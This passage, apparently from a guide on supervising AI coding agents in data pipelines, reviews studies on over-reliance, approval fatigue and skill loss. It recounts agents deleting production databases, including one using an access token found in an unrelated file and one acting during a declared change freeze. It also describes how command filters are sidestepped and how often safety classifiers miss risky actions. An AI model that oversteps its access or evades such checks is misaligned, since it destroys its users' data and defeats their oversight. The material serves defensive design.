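Later experiments suggest that stakes have limited influence. Shaw and Nave, researchers at the Wharton business school, gave people logic puzzles and a chatbot secretly programmed to give some wrong answers. Participants who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.0% of its wrong answers under ordinary conditions, and 42.3% when they earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They also followed slightly more of the chatbot's correct answers, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment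 combined money with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped, and engineers rarely get feedback on a join as quickly as the participants did on their answers.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people would decline to answer when they were unsure. They asked about small visual details in films, chosen so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one of their experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one:

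| | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Questions people declined to answer, without AI | 32% | 41% |
| Questions people declined to answer, with AI available | 2% | 8% |
| Requests for AI advice, out of six questions | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| Correct answers with AI available | 11% | 16% |

The stakes led people to seek less advice and answer more accurately, but they still rarely said they didn't know when the AI was available. Ten cents is a small sum, and participants had little reason to suspect that the AI would nearly always be wrong. If the effect carries over to pipelines, higher stakes may make an engineer check a revenue query more carefully but no more willing to hold it back until finance answers a question.

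People can also focus their checking on answers that are more likely to be wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could check an AI's answers through links or their own searches. When the interface showed uncertainty for the answer as a whole, they checked wrong answers more often than right ones. Participants who saw a more detailed display of uncertainty reported relying on the AI more than those who saw no uncertainty information, and one said they hadn't checked because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information.

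Outside experiments, most of the evidence is self-reported. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified an AI's output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. One participant came close to following the rule and was more likely to verify when a wrong answer would have a greater impact and when the answer seemed illogical. Others verified only answers that looked strange, which would not have helped with the $105,000 table. Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reviewed production code more strictly than internal or experimental code. This is consistent with the rule as long as the experimental code stays out of production, though the paper treats it as an inconsistency.

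In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers required additional human review for high-risk changes, and 65% wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Less reassuringly, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of seven types of agent action without close review more often than the others did. They may have had other safeguards or used agents more.

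Wu and colleagues also asked how much independence developers gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities only 2.1%. These activities are a crude measure of stakes, since documentation can matter a great deal and planning very little. Much of the remaining variation may also come from individual developers treating activities differently. Still, the result suggests that how much checking a change gets could depend more on which engineer picks it up than on the kind of work. A team can test this by giving the same few changes to several engineers and asking each which checks she would make.

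## Automation, approval and limits on what an agent may change

If an agent writes a transformation in ten minutes and an engineer spends two hours rebuilding it to check it, the agent has saved no time. But somebody still has to answer for a wrong revenue figure, so companies that use agents are asking people to take responsibility for work that nobody has repeated. These companies can ask people to approve more of what the agent does, or limit the damage it can do without approval.

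### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a similar problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can. The operators must then do the tasks the designers couldn't automate and watch the machine.

Watching an automated system is hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also says an operator has "an impossible task" if the company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than she does. She can't check those decisions by making them herself, so she can only judge whether they look acceptable.

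Taking over from automation is also hard. An operator who controls a plant by hand knows what it has been doing and what it will probably do next. This knowledge takes time to build, so some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who steps in only when the automation fails lacks this knowledge, and their skills may have faded.

Much of this applies to data pipelines. If an agent handles the date conversions, the engineer is left with a question about refunds and a join that has failed three times. She has to work on these without having seen the odd values she would have come across while writing the earlier steps herself.

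Agents can also hide faults. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can compensate for a failure until the failure is too large to control, and she recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Suppose some of the online shop's orders arrive without a total, and the agent replaces the missing values with zero so that the nightly load succeeds. It would be better for the load to stop with an error, because the zeros will make reported revenue slightly too low for weeks.

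Bainbridge's argument is weaker when there is time to think. A warehouse can usually keep yesterday's table in place while an engineer spends an hour checking today's, whereas a pilot can't stop the aircraft to think. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Her paper is therefore a good argument against watching an agent work, but a much weaker one against checking its results before anyone uses them.

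### Approving every step

Wu and colleagues describe five levels of agent autonomy, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Coding agents have often made the user an approver by asking permission before they run a command or change a file. This lets the user stop a deletion before it happens, which a later review can't do. The user may also know something the agent doesn't, such as which of two databases holds the live orders.

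People soon stop reading approval requests. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, calls this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That could be reasonable, since most commands are safe, so Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks each action instead of the user, and it blocked 89% of the same commands.

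Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than an engineer connected to her company's order data. But even if engineers at work caught problems at four times the testers' rate, they would catch only 54%.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The prompts may be part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most prompts show a raw command on a single line. An engineer who sees a request to delete volume `3d2c42fb` can't tell from the command whose data is on it. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of the individual requests, which suggests that people engage more with proposals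 they can understand. Some of them probably wanted a different plan, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they caught a problem.

Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review an agent's actions carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver.

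In a small study described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people used "Always Allow" just to get rid of approval prompts. The study also tested a system that limits what each "Always Allow" covers, and participants granted these narrower permissions 3.5 times as often. An engineer could likewise allow all writes to a development area, rather than all SQL.

### Reviewing the result

An engineer can let the agent run and then check the result instead of approving each command. She can judge a finished table with its row counts and totals better than she can judge 200 separate commands, and she interrupts her other work only once.

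Some evidence suggests that this saves time. Anthropic says that users on business plans who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. They may have been more productive to begin with, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure whether the code is right. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weak evidence because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

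Reviewing results also moves the work to the end, where it piles up. Kerner (2026), in VentureBeat's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers conclude that people can't keep up. Some of the answers were:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
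|---|---|
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in software delivery | 45% |
| Reviews have become slower since adopting AI | 38% |
| Reviews have become faster since adopting AI | 25% |
| The organisation relies on AI agents to review code those agents wrote | 47% |
| Developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it | 82% |
| The organisation has clear, consistently applied standards for such reviews | 14% |
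| The organisation tracks defects that reach production | 22% |

The 47% and the 82% are compatible, since a team can use both kinds of review. But the manual reviews may not be thorough. When asked how well they understand the AI-written code, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. In a transformation, one such detail is whether a join drops guest orders. Few organisations count the defects that get through, so most can't know how well their reviews work.

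Respondents also disagree about who is responsible. When one agent writes a change, another reviews it and a program merges it, 48% would hold the person who requested the change accountable, and 14% would hold the person who approved it accountable. A data team can settle this in advance by naming an owner for each table.

### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and the classifier in Anthropic's experiment blocked as large a share of dangerous commands late in a session as early on. But how much it catches depends heavily on the test. The same classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks in a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an earlier test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the classifier missed 81% of the risky actions. It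 missed many of them because the agent made the change by editing a file rather than running a command.

The difference between 7% and 81% is not very surprising. A reviewer of this kind would probably stop an agent from deleting the `orders` table. But it could easily miss an edit to a settings file that shortens the lookback window from seven days to two, because many such edits are legitimate.

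These tests concern dangerous actions, and a faulty join isn't dangerous in that sense. The nearest evidence on faulty code is the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, in which models wrote better tests when they hadn't seen the code. An AI reviewer may likewise do better if it reads the request and the data before the author's SQL. Using another company's model for the review might also reduce the mistakes that author and reviewer share, though not those caused by an unclear request.

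### Read-only access by default

People need to approve far fewer steps if an agent's mistakes can't reach anything important. The most basic limit is to give the agent its own database account, which can read the shop's tables but write only to a separate area:

```sql
grant usage on schema shop to pipeline_agent;
grant select on all tables in schema shop to pipeline_agent;
grant usage, create on schema agent_dev to pipeline_agent;
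```

Telling an agent not to change anything doesn't remove its ability to do so. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. In 56 of them, the agent didn't follow an explicit instruction. In one well-known case, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). The freeze evidently hadn't removed the agent's write access.

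Blocking particular commands is not much safer. In 52 of the reports, a filter had checked the text of a command rather than its effect. If a filter blocks the usual command for deleting files, an agent can write a Python program that deletes them. In SQL, a filter on `drop table` would still allow `delete from orders`. Bainbridge similarly recommended checking the effects of people's actions in most cases, because such a check works whatever strategy they use. A database can apply this kind of check by rejecting every write from the agent's account.

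Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting or overwriting the source data. It wouldn't prevent the error in the query that returned €250, because that query only reads two tables. An agent can also copy customers' addresses into a report where they don't belong, so its read access should be limited too. In dbt Labs' *Roundup*, Tristan Handy says whoever creates a dataset should work out who gets read and write access to it.

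### Isolated copies

The safest place for an agent to build pipelines is a copy of the warehouse with no connection to the live one. If the agent deletes a table there or runs half a migration, the engineer can throw the copy away. The agent can also try things without asking permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a sandbox, a similarly restricted environment, reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

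An isolated copy contains mistakes only until someone moves the work into production. A faulty transformation that looks fine in the copy will still be faulty in production. A copy that is too small can also hide faults. For example, a 1% sample of shipments would hide most of the split orders. A full copy avoids that but contains every customer's personal data, which the team then has to protect in two places.

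Sandboxes can also fail because they are inconvenient. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes sometimes blocked legitimate work such as running tests. The tool then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and after repeated offers users tended to turn the sandbox off. A team that wants to keep its sandbox on has to make sure the agent can do its ordinary work inside it.

### Building and testing before publishing

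With a copy or without one, the pipeline can build each new table under a temporary name, test it, and replace the old one only if the tests pass. For the shop's table of shipped orders, the last step might be:

```sql
begin;
alter table shipped_orders rename to shipped_orders_old;
alter table shipped_orders_new rename to shipped_orders;
commit;
```

In databases that support it, `begin` and `commit` make both changes take effect together, so nobody finds the table missing. If the new version has 1,050 rows and the `unique` test on `order_id` fails, finance continues to see yesterday's version. The team should display the report's date so that finance knows it is a day old.

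Errors that the tests miss get published. The version with 980 rows and no guest orders passes the `unique` test, so it would replace the correct table unless the team also compares totals. Keeping the old table for a few weeks makes such a mistake easy to reverse if someone notices it in that time.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that works in a similar way. It holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and it shows the agent what each command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agents left them for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. Files are easier to compare than large tables, but the results suggest showing an agent the effects of its commands can help it correct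 itself.

### Staged schema migration

Renaming a table is enough when its structure stays the same. When the structure changes, every program that reads the table may need to change too, and they can't all do so at the same moment. A staged migration lets the old and new structures coexist. To move customers' cities into a table of dated addresses, the shop could:

1. Create the `addresses` table and leave the `city` column alone.
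2. Change the programs that record a customer's city so that they write to both places.
3. Copy the existing cities into `addresses` and compare the two every night.
4. Switch the reports to the new table one at a time.
5. Stop writing to `city`, rename it, and wait.
6. Delete it.

Until the fifth step, the shop can go back to the old column without losing data. The nightly comparison exposes copying mistakes. It also exposes programs that nobody remembered to change, because those programs update only one of the two places.

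The comparison can't expose a mistake that the old and new data share. If `city` has always held billing addresses and the new table is supposed to hold delivery addresses, the two will still match. Quarterly reports are also a risk, since they may still need the old column months after everything else has moved. If the column is renamed before it is dropped, a report that still needs it will fail with an error while the data still exists.

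An agent can do most of this work, but a person should approve the final deletion. In Kerner's article, CodeRabbit's chief executive says that changes to database schemas and migrations should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote them. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval prompts show whether an action is recoverable. For the sixth step, the prompt would name the backup and its expiry date.

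### Backups and spending limits

A backup lets the team recover from deletions and overwrites that the other safeguards don't prevent, but only if it survives the same accident. Copies don't survive if they are on the same disk as the database or if the hosting company deletes them along with it. The team also has to test the backup by restoring it to a separate database and comparing row counts with the original.

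Restoring a backup can't undo every mistake an agent makes. If the backup runs at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 11 p.m., 21 hours of orders are lost unless they are stored elsewhere. A leaked password stays leaked after a restore. And if a faulty job has been overwriting customers' cities for three months and the team keeps backups for only one month, every backup contains the errors. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 40% of the cases with a known outcome were at least partly unrecoverable, though people probably post about disasters more often than about easy repairs.

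Spending limits keep an agent from running up a large bill. Suppose an agent tries to fix a slow transformation overnight, and each attempt scans the shop's entire event log at a cost of $4. After 300 attempts, the bill is $1,200. A $100 limit would stop the agent after 25 attempts. A limit that cuts off a job halfway can leave a partly written table, so it works best when the agent builds tables under a temporary name. Spending limits don't prevent mistakes that cost nothing to make, which usually includes deleting a database.

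### Two deleted databases

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data engineering and related subjects. In early 2026 he lost its production database while working with Claude Code. He describes the incident in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and Fortune (2026) also covered it.

Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list, called the state, of what it controls. He had moved to a new laptop and left the state on the old one, so Terraform began to create everything again as if nothing existed. He stopped it and told the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state, and the agent unpacked it into its working folder. Terraform's state now listed the live system. The agent suggested running `terraform destroy` instead of deleting the duplicates one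 by one, and Grigorev agreed.

He had approved the command and knew Terraform well enough to teach it, but he didn't know that the list had changed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval prompts that link an action to the steps before it and show their combined consequence, which might have helped here.

The second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which contained the production database. It did so with a single request to Railway, the hosting company, using an access token it had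 found in an unrelated file.

| | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The founder approved the command | Nobody was asked |
| Access | The agent could delete production | The token covered the whole account |
| Isolation | Test and production systems shared one Terraform state | The test environment was separate, but the token worked outside it |
| Backups | Amazon's service deleted the automatic ones with the database | The recent ones disappeared with the volume, leaving one from three months earlier |
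| Delay before deletion | Protection against deletion was off | 48 hours on Railway's website, none for requests from programs |

Both companies got their data back because their hosts had kept copies that the companies couldn't see. Amazon took about 24 hours to make its copy available. Crane's customers spent at least a day reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails before Railway recovered the database.

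Crane, who had created the token to manage web addresses, says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but the website didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the agent had far more access than its task required, and an account-wide token in a forgotten file would have let it bypass the restrictions of the read-only database account described above. A team that sets up such an account should also search the agent's working environment for other credentials.

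A better model might make such mistakes less often, but in July Antipov (2026) reported another in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. Claude Opus 5 had confused a production database with a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data.

Railway now waits 48 hours before it carries out any deletion, including those requested by programs. Grigorev turned on deletion protection, moved his new project into a separate Terraform state, and exports a backup every night to storage that Terraform doesn't control. He decided against separate cloud accounts for testing and production, which he would want for a larger team but considers too much work for one person. The agent could therefore still reach the live database, and he relies on the exported backup to recover from a second accident.

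## Designs that strengthen the engineer's own ability

Access limits and backups protect the online shop's data whether or not its engineer understands the code. But she has to understand joins to notice that one has dropped guest orders, and she gets less practice with them if she leaves the SQL to an assistant.

An assistant strengthens an engineer's ability if, after months of using it, she can specify, check and repair pipelines without it better than she could before. A team could test this by giving her three exercises to do without AI, once before she starts using the assistant and again, in new versions, six months later. In these exercises, she turns a vague request from finance into a grain and some expected totals, looks for planted faults in a transformation, and repairs a pipeline that returns the wrong revenue. A colleague who hasn't used the assistant should do the same exercises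 for comparison, because people also improve with experience.

Nobody seems to have run such a test on data engineers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) explains why this kind of evidence is scarce. The companies behind AI assistants can see what people ask for and produce in millions of conversations, but not what those people can later do alone. Experiments measure that, but mostly with students and on a much smaller scale.

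### A trial with 52 programmers

The closest experiment is about learning a new tool on the job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 people who programmed in Python at least weekly to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. A random half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

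The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. (The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70% of the time. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily be chance. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four people in the other group didn't. Shen and Tamkin did this work at Anthropic, and the result runs against the company's commercial interest because it sells coding assistants.

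The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which probably helped them learn this skill.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
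| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. All 24 had the same assistant, so how people used it may matter more than whether they had it. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with, and those who kept asking for help with errors may have been struggling anyway.

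The trial lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, so it can't show the effects of months of use. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because users don't even have to think about what to ask.

### Replications and contrary results

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, did test an agent, with 54 computer science students who each built a small web-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Some worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users met more of the requirements and finished sooner, but they then did much worse on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given part was for. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations,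 slightly larger than in the Trio experiment.

Next, everyone had to extend their game without the agent. The former agent users did slightly better, but they had started from more complete code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that, the chatbot users did better.

With the agent, students who knew little about web development wrote code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but they understood it less well. A manager who judges engineers only by their finished transformations could miss the same gap in understanding. Students who pasted in the instructions or accepted edits automatically also tended to understand less. Users still preferred the agent.

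Other experiments found that AI can help people learn. Fan describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. Those who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. Liu and colleagues, in trials with 1,222 people, found an average drop of about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

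In both of these studies, people again chose how to use the AI, but Bastani and colleagues, whom Fan also cites, assigned students to different versions of it. About a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. Those given the ordinary version scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. This is the best evidence that designers can prevent much of the harm by changing what the assistant offers.

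These experiments tested people learning something new, so they don't show that an engineer who has written joins for ten years will forget how to write them.

The evidence on experienced developers is weaker. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, watched ten of them add features to an unfamiliar web application with a coding agent. One passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and another passed few but explained it well. The groups that most often asked the agent to verify its own changes did the least testing themselves. With ten participants, this result is only descriptive, but a team could check its own logs for the same habit.

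*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 others at work. Of those surveyed, 93% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them that they couldn't explain afterwards. People understood code better if they had written it or if it followed a convention their team shared, and seniority made little difference. This suggests that data teams could make AI-written transformations easier to understand, with little effort, by having them follow shared conventions. If a project's transformations normally add up payments per order before joining them to orders, a reader will notice one that doesn't.

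### Explaining a query in steps

An assistant can also make its work easier to check. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that describes each part of a SQL query as a numbered step in plain English. In the paper's example, a user asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022, and one step reads "Keep the records where month is January." She changes this to "between January and March" and adds a step for the year, and the tool rewrites the SQL to match. She can also click on a step to see the rows it produces, or point at a column name to find that column in the database.

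Thirty students, half of whom had never used SQL, spent ten minutes with each of three tools. With SQLucid, 85% of the answers they finished were right, compared with 67% with DIY, an earlier tool in which users choose replacement table and column names from a menu, and 56% with MISP, which asks multiple-choice questions about the query.

Another experiment found no benefit from such tools. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), Ning and colleagues gave 26 people queries that all contained errors. Participants fixed 55% of them when editing the SQL directly, 56% with DIY, 60% with a diagram of the query and 53% with MISP. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82).

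The two results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. SQLucid beat two other tools, but Tian and colleagues had no group that edited SQL by hand, so it might not beat an ordinary editor. The five participants who could write SQL fluently averaged 5.9 correct answers out of 8 with SQLucid and 3.8 with DIY, but the study didn't test them with plain SQL.

The SQLucid scores also include queries that needed no repair, since about 48% were right from the start. If that share holds for the answers participants finished, people fixed roughly 71% of the wrong queries with SQLucid and 37% with DIY. Both estimates are probably too high, because people tended to skip or run out of time on the harder questions.

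SQLucid still seems to have had a real advantage in how it let people make repairs. DIY users could replace a wrong column but couldn't add a missing condition or reorganise the query, while SQLucid users could add, delete or reword any step. In a follow-up with eight people, accuracy was 81.6% with the editable steps alone and only 84.3% with the highlighting and intermediate results as well. Participants in Ning and colleagues' study said that step-by-step explanations helped them find errors but gave them little help in checking their own repairs.

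The way Ning and colleagues classified tasks may also have hidden a benefit. If a participant ignored the tool and edited the SQL, the researchers counted the task as direct editing. Experienced users ignored the step-by-step explanations about half the time, and one said that most errors were visible at first glance, so the direct-editing group probably included a larger share of easy cases.

Both studies used models that are now far out of date, so their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. But people still need explanations with a newer assistant. In Ipeirotis and Zheng's experiment, people who could read and edit the SQL answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

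A data engineer would need a tool slightly different from SQLucid. "Match orders with shipments" accurately describes the join in the $105,000 table but doesn't reveal the fault. Showing that 1,000 rows went in and 1,050 came out would reveal it. The tool could also ask the engineer to predict the output row count before showing it.

### Showing values while the code runs

Live programming displays a program's values next to each line of code and updates them after every edit. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave such a display to 8 of 17 people judging AI-written Python. In one task, the code had to find the most common pair of letters in a text and, in a tie, choose the pair that came first alphabetically. None of the five AI suggestions handled ties correctly.

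Three of the nine people without the display accepted a wrong suggestion, compared with none of the eight who had it. One of the three believed the code resolved ties alphabetically because of a comment in it. Five of the eight with the display noticed the tie by looking at the intermediate values. In a second task, three people without the display and none with it ran out of time before judging the suggestions. With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.21 for each task).

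The display needs a complete, runnable program and a small input, and it doesn't fix the code. Some people used it to find the tie problem but ran out of time fixing it. In a warehouse, rerunning a transformation over thirty tables after every edit would be slow and expensive. The engineer could instead run it on the three hand-made orders from the unit test and see them become four rows at the join to shipments.

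### Committing to an answer first

A tool can also make people think before it shows them an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make meals lower in carbohydrates by replacing one ingredient. A simulated AI gave advice, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove a quarter of the time. Some people saw the advice immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

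| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Advice after a choice, a wait or a click | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The obstacles helped, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions. The experiment found no clear difference between the three obstacles, so it doesn't show that choosing first works better than waiting. People found the versions with obstacles more complex. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, people who faced an obstacle were no more accurate than those who saw the advice immediately.

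Later studies adapted the idea to longer AI output. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that asked novice programmers what each step of a program needed to do before showing them the code for that step. In a test with 42 people, this helped them judge their own ability more accurately than seeing the code with an explanation did, without increasing mental effort.

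Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues found less clear results in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest had no extra questions. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the what-if group the most, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions. The assumptions group was also less accurate than the group without questions after adjustment for differences between people and tasks. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions questions, but their results are too inconsistent to support this. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so user preference is a poor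 basis for choosing between such designs.

An AI wrote the assumptions questions, and people picked from the options it offered. An engineer who writes down "2,000 rows" has her own number to compare with the assistant's table. Writing down a number seems more promising than answering another question about the assistant's plan, though no experiment has compared the two.

### Which skills can lapse

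An engineer may reasonably ask why she should keep practising SQL. Accounting software replaced most hand calculation, and accountants moved on to work such as tax strategy. Current models pass nearly all the checks in some trials of dbt work, and people who check SQL often miss errors. If another AI can check a join better than she can, her time may be better spent agreeing definitions with finance and designing systems that limit the damage from mistakes. Shen and Tamkin themselves expect that remembering syntax will matter less than high-level design.

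Much of this argument is right. An engineer can safely forget the names of date functions and the layout of a dbt configuration file, because she can look them up and a mistake usually produces an error. She also doesn't need to be able to write a 300-line transformation from memory.

But work on definitions and design depends on understanding what queries do. If the engineer decides that a table should have one row per order, she also has to decide how to handle an order with two refunds, and she will think of that question only if she can picture the join. To check the assistant's version, she has to predict how many rows a join should return, recognise which records a query leaves out, and write a short query that could prove the assistant wrong. When a total is wrong, she has to trace the error back to the step that caused it. The debugging questions in the Trio quiz tested a skill close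 to this, and the AI group fell furthest behind on those questions.

A second AI can and should do many of these checks. It may still misread the request the same way the first did, and if the two disagree, somebody has to decide which is right. Bainbridge warned that people's skills fade when they step in only after a failure, and this applies to the person making that decision.

How much practice is worthwhile depends on what the engineer reviews. In the earlier illustration, she caught half of the remaining faults when reviewing a revenue metric, which prevented an average loss of $1,240 per review. If her skill faded until she caught only 30%, each review would prevent $744. Over 50 such reviews a year, that decline would cost the company about $24,800. Two hours of practice a week would cost roughly $10,000 a year, which would be worthwhile if it prevented the decline, but not if she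 reviewed only exploratory queries. Nobody has measured how quickly this skill fades or how much practice maintains it.

The case for practice is stronger for junior engineers. Writing hundreds of joins gives an engineer a sense of what can go wrong with the next one. A new engineer who delegates joins to AI from her first week may never develop that sense, and a few hours of study won't give it to her the way they can restore a faded skill.

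### A session with the shop's engineer

Engineers can practice as part of the job. In the following routine, the engineer writes down what she expects in advance, compares totals, and describes any repairs herself. Researchers have tested versions of these steps but not the whole routine.

On April 1, finance asks for March revenue after refunds. Before she opens the assistant, the engineer writes down what she expects. The table should have one row per paid order. A quick query finds 2,000 paid orders in March, worth $180,000, and the payment provider reports $4,200 in refunds for the month. The table should therefore have 2,000 rows and add up to $175,800. She gives the assistant the request and the grain, but keeps the totals to herself for now so that it can't adjust the code to match them. It writes:

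```sql
select
  paid_orders.order_id,
  paid_orders.order_total,
  coalesce(refunds.amount, 0) as refunded,
  paid_orders.order_total - coalesce(refunds.amount, 0) as net_revenue
from paid_orders
left join refunds on refunds.order_id = paid_orders.order_id
where paid_orders.order_date >= date '2026-03-01'
  and paid_orders.order_date < date '2026-04-01'
```

(`coalesce` puts a zero where an order has no refund.) She compares the result with her figures:

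| | Expected | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 2,000 | 2,010 | 2,000 |
| Order totals | $180,000 | $181,000 | $180,000 |
| Refunds | $4,200 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Revenue after refunds | $175,800 | $177,000 | $176,000 |

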